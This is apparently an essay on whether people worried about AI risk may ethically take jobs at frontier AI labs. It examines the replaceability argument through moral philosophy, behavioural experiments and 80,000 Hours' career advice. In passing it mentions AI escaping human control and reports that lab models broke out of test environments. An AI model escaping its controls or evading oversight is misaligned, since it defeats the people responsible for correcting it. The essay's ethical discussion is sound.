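Suppose the first four steps of the replaceability argument hold for an engineer offered a job helping to build more powerful AI models. If she declines, someone just as good takes the job the same week, and the models come out on the same day. Step 5 is that she therefore bears little responsibility for what the models do and may take the job. These two conclusions need separate arguments. Anthropic, for example, claims that it is permitted to take part but says it takes full responsibility.

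### George and Jim

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams used two cases in an attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. MacAskill discusses both cases in his paper on career choice.

George is a chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A factory that makes them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone far more zealous, who would advance the weapons further than George would.

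Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

A utilitarian would readily say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought George had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments. He thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, but added that this "is not to be found out just by asking the utilitarian's questions".

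Williams did not conclude that it is always wrong to do something terrible to stop somebody else from doing worse. He objected that utilitarianism makes the answer in Jim's case too obvious and can't explain why Jim should feel torn. He blamed what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, it makes no moral difference whether Jim or a soldier fires the shot. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for our own acts, so if George refuses, the weapons the other chemist makes are that chemist's doing.

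In both cases the substitute would do more harm, so the cases test the claim "better me than them" more than the claim "it makes no difference". If the other chemist would work exactly as hard as George, George would do the world no good by taking the job, and a utilitarian could recommend it only for the salary. Being completely replaceable might make it permissible to take a harmful job, but it can't be a moral reason to take one.

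### MacAskill's argument about harm

MacAskill uses Jim's case to defend people who take lucrative jobs in harmful industries and give much of the pay to charity. He asks which career someone has the most altruistic reason to choose, and leaves aside what anyone is obliged to do. The obvious objection is that such a donor resembles a surgeon who kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five others. He answers it roughly as follows:

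1. These jobs are competitive, so if the donor turns one down, somebody else will do it.
2. If the replacement would do at least as much harm to the same people, the donor makes none of them worse off by taking the job.
3. The donations make some people better off, possibly including some of the people whom the industry harms.
4. If those people understood the situation, they would want the donor to take the job, so the harm is no reason to refuse it.

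MacAskill's main example is Sophie, the graduate who could have been a charity doctor and is now considering work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, whichever engineer helped to release it. He sees no reason to think that Sophie would cause more emissions than her replacement. She might even cause less, since she cares about the harm and the typical petroleum engineer does not.

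That assumption is generous, because companies try to hire the person who will be best at the job, and a better petroleum engineer may get more oil out of the ground. Sophie may also increase the number of engineers instead of displacing one, and then the second step fails even if she is no better than anyone else.

The second step also fails if the donor changes who gets hurt. MacAskill imagines a donor who takes a job speculating on wheat, which makes prices more volatile and harms poor people. Another trader would have done about as much damage, but through different trades. She therefore harms some people who would otherwise have been safe, and they would not want her to take the job.

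Here he relies on intention instead. The trader foresees the harm but doesn't aim at it, and would gladly earn the same money some other way. If she does less harm than her replacement would, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. She then has a reason to take the job even if she gives nothing away. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, he compares her to a bomber who destroys an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Causing such harm can be justified only if the benefit is much greater, because causing harm matters more than producing an equal benefit, so it would not be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

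MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis that made mess kits and later ammunition, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else in his place would have. MacAskill says that anyone who objects to harmful careers has to explain why we admire Schindler.

Schindler's case refutes the claim that working for an evil organisation is always wrong, but it does little to excuse an ordinary replaceable employee. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports that German doctors who chose which prisoners at Auschwitz would live also used a replaceability argument, saying that the "horrible machinery would go on" whether or not they took part. They may well have been right, and Schindler could have said the same of his factories. People admire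 him because he sabotaged the work and saved lives, which a substitute would not have done.

### The hitman

MacAskill denies that his argument also justifies contract killing, although it seems to. He applies it to "morally controversial" careers, such as petrochemicals, arms and some kinds of finance, but not to "reprehensible" ones, such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer and child trafficker. He thinks a morally sensitive person could hardly do such work, and that anyone who did would find it harder to persuade others to become philanthropists. He adds that the moral reasons that don't depend on consequences are typically much stronger against these careers.

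*If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work*, a post on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, argues that replaceability sets no moral limit of its own. It also disputes MacAskill's practical reasons. Many people who think of themselves as good have done horrendous things, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres. Reputation doesn't separate the two groups of careers either, because many people despised bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, and surveys in Mexico found that an alarming number of adolescents wanted to be drug dealers or hit men.

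The post sets aside MacAskill's reasons that don't depend on consequences, which are the ones he most needs, though it isn't clear that they help him. Suppose a gang will have a man killed tonight no matter who accepts the contract. An altruist accepts it, kills him less painfully than the next candidate would have, and gives the fee to a malaria charity. The victim is slightly better off, other people are much better off, and nobody is worse off, so the case meets all the conditions that MacAskill sets for the petrochemical engineer. He can't exclude it on the grounds that the hitman intends to kill, because Jim intends to kill too, and MacAskill brings in intention only when the victims change.

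One difference is that the people who gain in Jim's case are the captives themselves. As long as nobody knows whom Jim will pick, each captive has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if he accepts and none if he refuses, so all twenty have good reason to beg him to accept. The hitman's victim gains only a less painful death. An argument based on this difference would allow Jim to shoot and forbid the hitman to kill, but to excuse taking part it would require much more than that nobody ends up worse off.

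The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests another limit in the comments on the post. He would call a career reprehensible if it involves acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, and would let replaceability count only for careers that do harm indirectly. The post's author replies with the example of ten hitmen who each give their victim a dose of poison too small to kill. No single dose violates the victim's right to life in the usual way, but the job still seems reprehensible.

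Cholbi makes a similar distinction in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*. He counts work as wrong in itself if it involves killing or severely injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm. His examples include keeping the Mafia's accounts and developing deadlier germs for warfare. On both his view and Chappell's, replaceability matters only once one has decided on other grounds that the work is not wrong in itself.

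Cholbi uses replaceability to argue that people may turn down good jobs. His example is Gina, a biochemist who could lobby for the approval of a drug that would help hundreds of premature babies a year, but would rather do laboratory research. Several of her classmates could do the lobbying, so he sees no reason why the duty should fall on her. In his view, she has to do only her fair share of improving the world, meaning what would fall to her if everybody did their part. Someone can consistently accept this and still reject the replaceability excuse for harmful work, because a willing substitute doesn't make it necessary for anyone to do harm.

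### Complicity

Some philosophers hold that people can be responsible for a wrong without making any difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that hardly any crew member could have much changed the amount of destruction. He argues that each was still accountable for it because each intentionally took part in what they did together. His view resembles the principle about groups that Parfit proposed and later gave up, but Kutz bases accountability on the intention to take part, not on what the group could have prevented.

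If Kutz is right, an engineer can't escape responsibility for what a lab does by pointing out that the lab could have hired somebody else. It is less clear how much she is responsible for. The bomber crews knew that their joint task was to destroy a city. The staff of an AI lab share the aim of building a powerful model, but almost none of them want it to kill anyone. Applying Kutz's view to them requires deciding how far a member of a group is responsible for harm that the whole group hoped to avoid.

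In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the main wrong is, what the person knew, how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose, and how much they contributed. Replaceability bears mainly on the last factor. An engineer the lab could easily replace may contribute little that is essential, but she may still know exactly what the lab is doing and want it to succeed.

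Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, which helped the killers too. The agencies could have been justified in staying and still have had to answer for that help. Schindler was also complicit, in supplying an army, but the lives he saved justified it. His example therefore doesn't count against this account of complicity. The account also shows how someone can accept one half of step 5 and reject the other.

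### Integrity

MacAskill grants, at least for the sake of argument, that George has a reason to refuse the weapons job. He then describes two kinds of people to whom George's reason doesn't apply.

The first are people with no deep commitment against the work. Many graduates don't object to finance or oil on principle, and some are young enough to be still deciding what they believe. A climate campaigner might feel unable to work for an oil company but be comfortable working in management consultancy.

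The second group is people whose commitment rests on a mistake. Suppose the campaigner hates the idea of working for an oil company because people who do so usually damage the environment. MacAskill says that if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, integrity requires her to revise her commitment. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing costs. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

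This reply may prove too much, because it would also remove George's reason to refuse the job. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and he would slow their development by taking the job. By MacAskill's reasoning, his commitment also rests on a mistake. George keeps his reason only if a person can be committed to not making weapons, as well as to there being fewer of them. Showing that a substitute would do worse doesn't refute that commitment, because it isn't a mistaken belief about consequences. The campaigner may have the same kind of commitment.

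MacAskill also considers the risk that people will change. They may burn out in jobs they hate, or pick up the values of their wealthy colleagues and stop giving. He suggests that they join a community of like-minded people, announce their intentions publicly, or even sign a legally binding deed to donate. They could also try the job for a year or two and see how it goes. These measures can protect the donations, but they do less to protect the donor's judgment about how much harm the work does. A commenter on the Oxford post gives the example of a hitman who starts out donating his fees and sparing some of his targets, and asks whether he would still do so after ten years among criminals.

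### Which conditions hold for capabilities work

MacAskill's conditions can be tested on an engineer who thinks AI is dangerous but considers a job making models more powerful.

**It is doubtful that the replacement would do at least as much harm.** If one more recruit usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, as Todd estimated, the lab gets somewhat more work done because she joined. The effect on when AI arrives may be tiny, but MacAskill's first argument requires that nobody be worse off, so it fails if everyone's risk rises even slightly. It is also unlikely that everybody affected would ask her to take the job, because someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure could want the lab to hurry, while someone healthy who fears AI could want it to wait.

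**The harm would fall on the same people.** Whether this is true depends on the harm. If an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone, the victims would be the same whoever built it, at least if it arrived at about the same time. In that respect the engineer is like Sophie at the petrochemical company. But if criminals used a particular model to attack a hospital, the victims might have been safe had a different team built a slightly different model, so the engineer is more like the wheat trader.

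**The harm is unintended.** This holds for nearly everyone who works at an AI lab.

**The benefit is much greater than the harm.** The benefit has to be one that a substitute would not have provided, so she can't count the lab's medical discoveries if her replacement would have contributed to them just as much. Her donations do count. Suppose they save 200 lives over her career, and her work raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive by one in a hundred million (both numbers are invented). The expected harm is

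8 billion ÷ 100 million = 80 deaths,

so the donations save two and a half times as many people as she can expect to harm. If the increase in risk is one in ten million, the expected harm is 800 deaths, four times what the donations save. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart.

**The career is not reprehensible.** Writing code to train a model is legal, and most people would not say it violates anyone's rights. But someone who believes that AI labs are gambling with everybody's lives without their consent might well say it does. This disagreement is mainly about how dangerous the work is, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that the engineer was replaceable. If she thinks the danger is grave, she has more to answer for than a colleague who sincerely thinks it is small, although the lab could replace either just as easily. She is also closer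 to George, because she would be spending her working life on something she thinks should not happen yet.

MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest for someone whose pay or position lets them do a great deal of good that a substitute would not. It is much weaker for someone who shares the fears, keeps the salary and does the job as anyone else would.

### How people judge someone who was replaceable

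Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge the replaceability excuse. Their results help explain why it is persuasive, but they can't settle whether it is a good excuse.

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) told participants about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. In each scene the village had built its ship, and participants saw how many other people of each trade could have stepped in. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible each of the three workers was for the ship.

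The researchers predicted that people would hold a helper less responsible the more likely it was that someone else could have replaced them. Their model calculates this likelihood with the earlier formula for the chance that at least one substitute steps in, but allows some candidates to be more likely to agree than others.

In the first experiment, 50 people judged craftspeople and another 50 judged gears in a machine. Responsibility fell as the number of replacements rose from zero to three, and the first replacement made the most difference. By the model's estimates, a craftsperson nobody could have replaced would score about 88, and one somebody would certainly have replaced would score about 60, so replaceability reduced responsibility by about a third. The model was the best fit for 32 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople, but the other 18 came closer to treating the helpers as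 equally responsible because all of them had helped.

A second experiment, with 100 new participants, varied how busy the possible replacements were. A craftsperson with four mostly free replacements scored 63.3 on average, and one with four very busy replacements scored 69.5. Both had the same number of other carpenters in the village, so participants were responding to the chance that one of them would have helped. A third experiment also varied the helper's own availability. Participants tended to assign more responsibility to helpers who had been likely to help from the start, though the effect was clear only for gears.

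These experiments concern **causal responsibility** (how much someone or something contributed to a result). People gave similar answers about gears, which nobody can blame, and all the outcomes were good. Wu and Gerstenberg expect people to blame a replaceable person less for a bad outcome too, but they didn't test it. They also cite earlier research in which people held the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out, possibly because the second person seemed easier to replace. If that applies to AI, the public will blame founders more than engineers, whether or not the founders were actually harder to replace.

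### How people use the excuse

People in power also use the excuse. When British MPs wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia in October 2016, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries "would happily supply arms with nothing like the same compunctions". Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, the company would have found another chief financial officer, "but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues quote both men.

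The best-known experiment on the subject is a 2013 study by Armin Falk and Nora Szech. Some participants chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a mouse. Others bargained in a market over how to split €20, and if a buyer and a seller agreed, a mouse died. People in the market were more willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less. *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a press release from the University of Bonn, gives "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will" as one of the excuses available in markets with many traders.

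That excuse can't explain the whole result, because the difference also appeared with only one buyer and one seller, when nobody else could sell the mouse if the seller refused. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out a further problem with the comparison, which is that people who decided alone did so once, while people in the market traded for ten rounds. In a new experiment, participants could take money for themselves or let the researchers pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. Bartling and colleagues varied the market and the number of rounds separately, and found that repetition, not the market, made people more selfish.

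Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly. In their experiment, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die, and 46.0 per cent took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others would do. Anyone who chose the money received €10, and if even one person in the group chose it, all eight of the group's mice died. In the groups 58.6 per cent took the money, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

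A participant was **pivotal**, or able to decide the outcome, only if the other seven people in the group all refused the money. People who thought this unlikely were much more willing to take it. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2017), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else in their group had taken the money, only one took it. The researchers estimate that if people had decided alone about eight mice instead of one, only 8.9 per cent would have let them die.

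The excuse was even better supported than the participants realised. About half of them put their chance of being pivotal above 10 per cent. If each of the other seven refused with probability 0.414, the share who did so overall, the true chance was

0.414⁷ ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 500. A person who refused would almost certainly have given up €10 for nothing. Yet the groups killed all their mice, while the people who decided alone saved more than half of theirs. As with the labs that each gain little by pausing alone, individually accurate excuses added up to a result that many of the participants didn't want. On the researchers' estimates, the average participant valued the eight mice at about €71, seven times what anyone received for letting them die.

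About 18 per cent of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference still turned down the money. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these people follow a moral rule whatever the consequences, though they allow that some may have made a mistake.

Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. The share who kept the money was 39.7 per cent among people deciding alone, 58.3 per cent in groups that decided simultaneously, and 72.1 per cent in groups that decided one after another and could see earlier choices. Once somebody in a sequential group had taken the money and destroyed the donation, hardly anyone after them refused it. Learning what other people had done made the excuse stronger. When participants made the same choice a second time, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points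 in the simultaneous groups and 14.2 in the sequential ones, but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

Romagnoli and Ziegler found a similar effect in markets where people could trade many units. Moral behaviour broke down completely, mainly because traders reasoned that others would trade if they didn't. Traders with experience of the market also came to underestimate how moral other people were, which made the excuse seem stronger than it was.

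### The role of social norms

Social norms may limit the use of the excuse. In a 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the "replacement excuse" when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could otherwise have done so. In the version published in 2023 under the same title, Bartling and Özdemir say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

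The caution seems right, because most people would presumably condemn gassing a healthy mouse for €10, yet participants in Falk and colleagues' groups did it more often when they expected others to. Romagnoli and Ziegler also found that changes in social norms did not explain their results. A norm may do little to stop people from using the excuse unless it is very clear or they expect others to follow it.

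The excuse can also weaken the norm against selfish behaviour. Danzer and Holzmann studied consumers who could tell themselves that somebody else would buy if they didn't. The excuse changed how common participants thought selfish behaviour was and how acceptable they thought others would find it. It also reduced their moral reluctance to consume selfishly.

There is no settled norm about capabilities work. Some people regard it as among the most harmful things an engineer can do, and others as an ordinary or even admirable job. If Bartling and Özdemir's first result is right, people use the excuse most freely in settings like this. Each engineer who takes a job on those grounds may also make the work look a little more acceptable to the next, which is the opposite of what Glover hoped a principled refusal would do.

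## Career advice about jobs at frontier AI labs

When 80,000 Hours started, the replaceability argument was one of its key ideas. Its advice on frontier labs now gives the argument very little weight. The change took more than ten years and included a public apology.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

The early post on whether donors may go into banking also considered whether taking such a job makes the industry look respectable. 80,000 Hours thought one person's choice would hardly influence anybody, unless the person was "a particularly messianic figure". The post left two harder problems to later posts in the series: what happens when everyone assumes that someone else will do the dirty work, and whether there are things nobody should take part in, whatever the consequences.

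In 2015 Todd apologised for how 80,000 Hours had used the replaceability argument. He wrote that it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had offered this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He said it had also been slow to correct people who ignored the harm or good a job does because someone else would do the job anyway. He feared that some readers had turned down jobs at valuable organisations, including 80,000 Hours, as a result.

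For people who couldn't find out what an employer would do without them, Todd recommended relying on things that are easier to judge, such as how well they suit the job. Someone who suits a job well is probably hard to replace.

The June 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* did not discuss replaceability. The organisation called advancing AI capabilities "probably harmful" overall, but thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. For people early in their careers, it considered the skills and contacts they would gain more important than the direct effect of their work.

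Over the following year, OpenAI's board fired Altman, he returned, and several senior safety staff left, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had publicly promised. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), substantially revised in August 2024, is more wary. It advises readers to avoid the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including sales, HR and operations, unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It still recommends many jobs in safety research, security and policy.

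In the revised review, 80,000 Hours also addresses the replaceability argument directly and concludes that it "isn't that strong". An offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High pay and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case more talent means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that people who believe a job would do harm have a strong common-sense reason not to take it, even if someone else would.

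The point about supply is consistent with Todd's estimate that one more recruit usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs. The point about pay is weaker, since labs can raise pay sharply even when a recruit adds few jobs. The least convincing reason is that replaceability is usually "too hard to model" to be an important factor. Leaving it out has the same effect as assuming that nobody else would fill the post, which puts the figure at 1. If the true figure is between 0.2 and 0.8, 0.5 is a better guess.

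80,000 Hours has updated some details since 2024 but has not changed this advice. In July 2026 its job board stopped listing senior and mid-career posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its announcement, *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), explains that the board's manager thinks AI could transform the world within five years. The announcement did not change the policy on lab jobs.

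80,000 Hours had already made that policy stricter. In early 2024 it still defended its listings by saying that a lab job could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles". That July, a post titled *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accused OpenAI of recklessness and manipulation. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on the board but limited the company's listings to security and direct safety work. The board now lists 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security.

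The board's staff have also said they would not list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than the next candidate. They consider this too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger.

80,000 Hours has a conflict of interest, and its review discloses one connection to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

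### Eleven anonymous answers

Before writing its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risks should take roles that advance AI capabilities. It chose people it considered well informed and knew to disagree, so the answers do not show how common each view is. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their full answers.

One respondent thought that people worried about AI could do capabilities work without speeding it up much. About 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the number by 1/6,000. This is a different argument from replaceability, because it assumes that the newcomer adds a whole researcher and that nobody loses a place. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the newcomer would bring forward a year's progress by

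365 × 24 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 1.5 hours.

Another respondent objected that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of total progress. If 100 people produced half of it (an invented figure), each would account for 0.5 per cent, 30 times as much as 1/6,000, and would bring forward a year's progress by almost two days. That is close to Christiano's guess of "a few tenths of a percent" for his own effect. The two respondents could both be right, one about an ordinary researcher and the other about somebody like Christiano.

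Several answers depended more on the type of work than on the person. One respondent was most worried about work that removes an obstacle to general AI, such as making very large models more efficient to train. Such work might matter less if it resembled what others were doing anyway. The respondent also told students not to worry, since most student projects have little effect.

Another person thought that a capabilities job at a major lab could be worthwhile for someone able to build trust between labs. But if that employee had an insight that would bring general AI forward by six months, they should probably keep it from their employer.

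The two firmest opponents were worried about how others would respond to an employee's work, as well as about the labour itself. One said it was unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or show off results that attract more people and money to the field. The other advised against advancing capabilities at all, and said that anyone who had to do so should do it in private. An engineer whose labour is easy to replace could still greatly accelerate AI development by publishing a result that other companies copy.

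Even some respondents who favoured lab jobs warned that people absorb their colleagues' views. One said they would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn, made friends there and came to think the risks were overblown without hearing a good argument for that. These respondents advised keeping friends who worry about AI, and taking a junior capabilities job for the skills but not in the hope of changing the company.

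### Should anyone join?

Some people advise engineers never to work at a frontier lab, in any role. They reply to "better me than the alternative" by identifying three assumptions behind it:

1. The applicant would be no better at the job than another engineer, so the lab's models would not improve any faster.
2. The applicant would make a real difference to safety.
3. The applicant could not do more good outside the lab, for example in policy.

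They allow that the first assumption may be true, but only if the applicant is not too good at the job. They doubt the second because commercial pressure shapes the labs' safety research and many of the people who tried to steer OpenAI from inside have left. They think the third is wrong, since much of the public favours regulation and a crisis can change policy quickly. The third assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because the heads of several frontier companies have called for a slowdown.

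Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that even safety researchers do harm at frontier AI labs, because their methods help turn models into products and their presence reassures politicians and idealistic recruits. Ellen does not deny that the labs would fill the posts anyway, but would prefer them to hire less talented people. Ellen also hopes that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would notice, as it would not if one applicant quietly declined.

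A commenter on Ellen's post defended taking capabilities jobs, arguing that the labs may well build superintelligence with or without people who care about safety, and that somebody else would do the engineering about as well but without the same concerns. The commenter added that an engineer who builds the models may also see developments that the company hides from its safety staff, and that colleagues may find the engineer's worries harder to dismiss than the safety staff's.

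In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a different argument for capabilities work. He thought the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, but he warned against using this as "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument assumes that others will build dangerous systems anyway, so it has the same weakness as other claims that treat rivals' plans as fixed. It also doesn't show that any particular engineer is needed for the defence.

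Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained in November 2025 why he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he went on to co-write *Claude's Constitution*. Carlsmith thought that the technology these companies are building had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He believed that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. But he thought he could be right to work there even if it did more harm than good, so long as his own work did good.

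Carlsmith is right to separate whether a lab does harm from whether joining it does harm. Suppose a lab does 1,000 units of harm a year, and a new safety researcher prevents three units but adds one by making the product more attractive. By joining a harmful company, the researcher has reduced total harm by two units. The same reasoning can count against joining a good one. Someone who takes a job speeding up training at the most responsible lab can't claim credit for all the good the lab does, because most of it would happen anyway.

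Carlsmith also wrote that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will. He thought the answer in principle was to make sure nobody builds it until people know how to do so safely. He didn't use this justification for his own job. He thought his background made him especially well suited to helping design Claude's character, which implies that he would be hard to replace.

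He accepted one drawback, which is that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety. The next candidate for a post there may therefore be just as worried about the risks. A cautious engineer differs more from the likely substitute at a company with few such people. In a May 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd thought that the first few cautious people at a company might greatly improve safety by taking the easiest opportunities. But he added that most people who disagree with their employer's mission leave within a couple of years. Cautious engineers are therefore hardest to keep at the companies where they would make the most difference.

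Todd thought that much of the disagreement about lab jobs came from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. That can't be the whole explanation, because Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite his own estimate of the risk. Karnofsky works there too, although Wiblin reports that he sees only about a 50% chance of things going well if humanity stays reckless. Todd more convincingly adds that the people most opposed to joining also think that alignment research has no real hope of working and that only a long pause would help.

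Jacob Coxon made the opposite decision in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he left the industry, so no rival lab gained his work. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

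The loss of one researcher's work was probably the smallest effect of Coxon's departure. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk over the following days. The company heads' calls for a slowdown added to that attention. This was an exception to the early 80,000 Hours view that one person's choice of job influences hardly anybody. But Coxon's impact also depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments, so the public may have been ready to listen to the next insider who quit. Most resignations attract far less notice, so expecting to make news by leaving is a poor reason to join a lab.

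### Counting harm and good the same way

People who call their capabilities work replaceable should have to explain why their safety work, influence or donations are not. For example, the commenter who replied to Ellen said that a substitute in a safety job would be less skilled as well as less concerned about safety, but that a substitute in a capabilities job would do the work "just about as well". Both claims could be true, but applicants for the two kinds of job come from much the same pool, so the difference needs an explanation.

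It can decide the result. Suppose an engineer's capabilities work does 10 units of harm, and the engineer's influence on colleagues does 4 units of good (both invented). If only a tenth of the harm is additional but all of the good is, the balance is

4 − (0.1 × 10) = 3 units of good.

If half of each is additional, it becomes

(0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 10) = −3 units.

The engineer's job and abilities are the same in both calculations.

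An engineer's donations usually wouldn't have happened anyway, because the next engineer would probably give away very little. Todd's 2015 claim that donations are "not at all replaceable" was too strong, though, since another donor might have paid for the same project. In the introduction to Todd's 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution concluded that ambitious projects could find plenty of funding. Giving to a popular AI safety group may therefore change less than giving to something other donors have overlooked.

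**Scarce skills** pass the test if they are scarce for safety work specifically. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety roles are very hard to fill because they require long experience and a detailed understanding of the risks. Carlsmith has skills of this kind from years of writing about AI risk. Exceptional talent for machine learning in general does not pass, because it would make a researcher just as hard to replace on the team that trains the models as on a safety team.

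Unusual motives matter only in a job with enough freedom to act on them. The head of a team can decide what to test before a release, but a junior engineer who makes chips run faster usually can't. 80,000 Hours says the hope of changing a company's culture should not be a big reason to join it. Some safety work would happen whatever the engineer's motives, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them.

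Critics of lab jobs can make the opposite mistake of ignoring replaceability. One of the anonymous respondents wrote that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because the choice both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. This assumes that nobody else would have filled either job. If each job would otherwise have gone to someone half as productive, the choice has half the claimed effect on each side, though it is still worth making. The runner-up for the safety job may also go into capabilities work, which would cancel part of the gain.

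Some critics hold that researchers at the frontier are not interchangeable and that the best candidate is often far better than the second best. That gives a leading researcher good reason to doubt the replaceability argument, but it gives the thousandth engineer at a large company little reason to. And if one more capabilities engineer brings disaster closer, critics need a reason to think that one more safety researcher can't push it further away. Ellen and those who advise never joining expect the safety work itself to fail, but that objection would be just as important if every applicant were irreplaceable.

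### One applicant and two jobs

Suppose an engineer called Nadia has two job offers from the same lab. One is to make training more efficient, and the other is to build tools that detect when a model is deceiving its users. She believes that AI could cause a catastrophe and wants to reduce the risk. The numbers in this example are invented.

The capabilities job does 10 units of harm. It also teaches her more than the safety job would, which will let her do 2 extra units of good later. The safety job does 6 units of good, but also 2 units of harm because more trustworthy models sell better. Its net effect is 4 units of good. If the lab finds a substitute for either job, that person would do 90 per cent as much good and harm in the job. The substitute would not add the 2 units of later good from the training, because that person is unlikely to go into safety work.

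| What the lab does if she declines | Capabilities job | Safety job |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a substitute for either job | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.4 |
| Finds one only for the capabilities job | −1 + 2 = 1 | 4 |
| Finds one only for the safety job | −10 + 2 = −8 | 0.4 |
| Finds nobody for either | −10 + 2 = −8 | 4 |

The capabilities job is better only if the lab can easily fill both posts and the substitute would do more than 84 per cent as much capabilities work as she would. But if she is that easy to replace at the lab, she should look elsewhere. 80,000 Hours notes that government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match the companies' pay. If an institute would otherwise leave a post empty, and she could do 3 units of good in it, that job is better than either of the lab's offers in the top row.

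She should therefore start by asking the lab Todd's question from 2015, which is what it would do if it couldn't hire her. A recruiter may not answer frankly, so she should also ask how long each post has been open and how many people passed the final interview last time. If the safety post has been open for eight months and the capabilities post has three good finalists, she should take the safety job. If the lab would give the capabilities work to AI agents, it would mainly need more computing power to replace her. But the same may be true of the safety work, so she has to ask about both.

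Other questions test whether the safety job would really do 4 units of good:

- **Could the company move her to other work?** 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering people who applied for safety roles towards other jobs. If the manager won't rule this out, she should treat part of the safety job as a capabilities job.
- **What has the team changed in the past year?** A delayed release or a redesigned model is a good answer. If the manager can name only published papers, she should lower her estimate.
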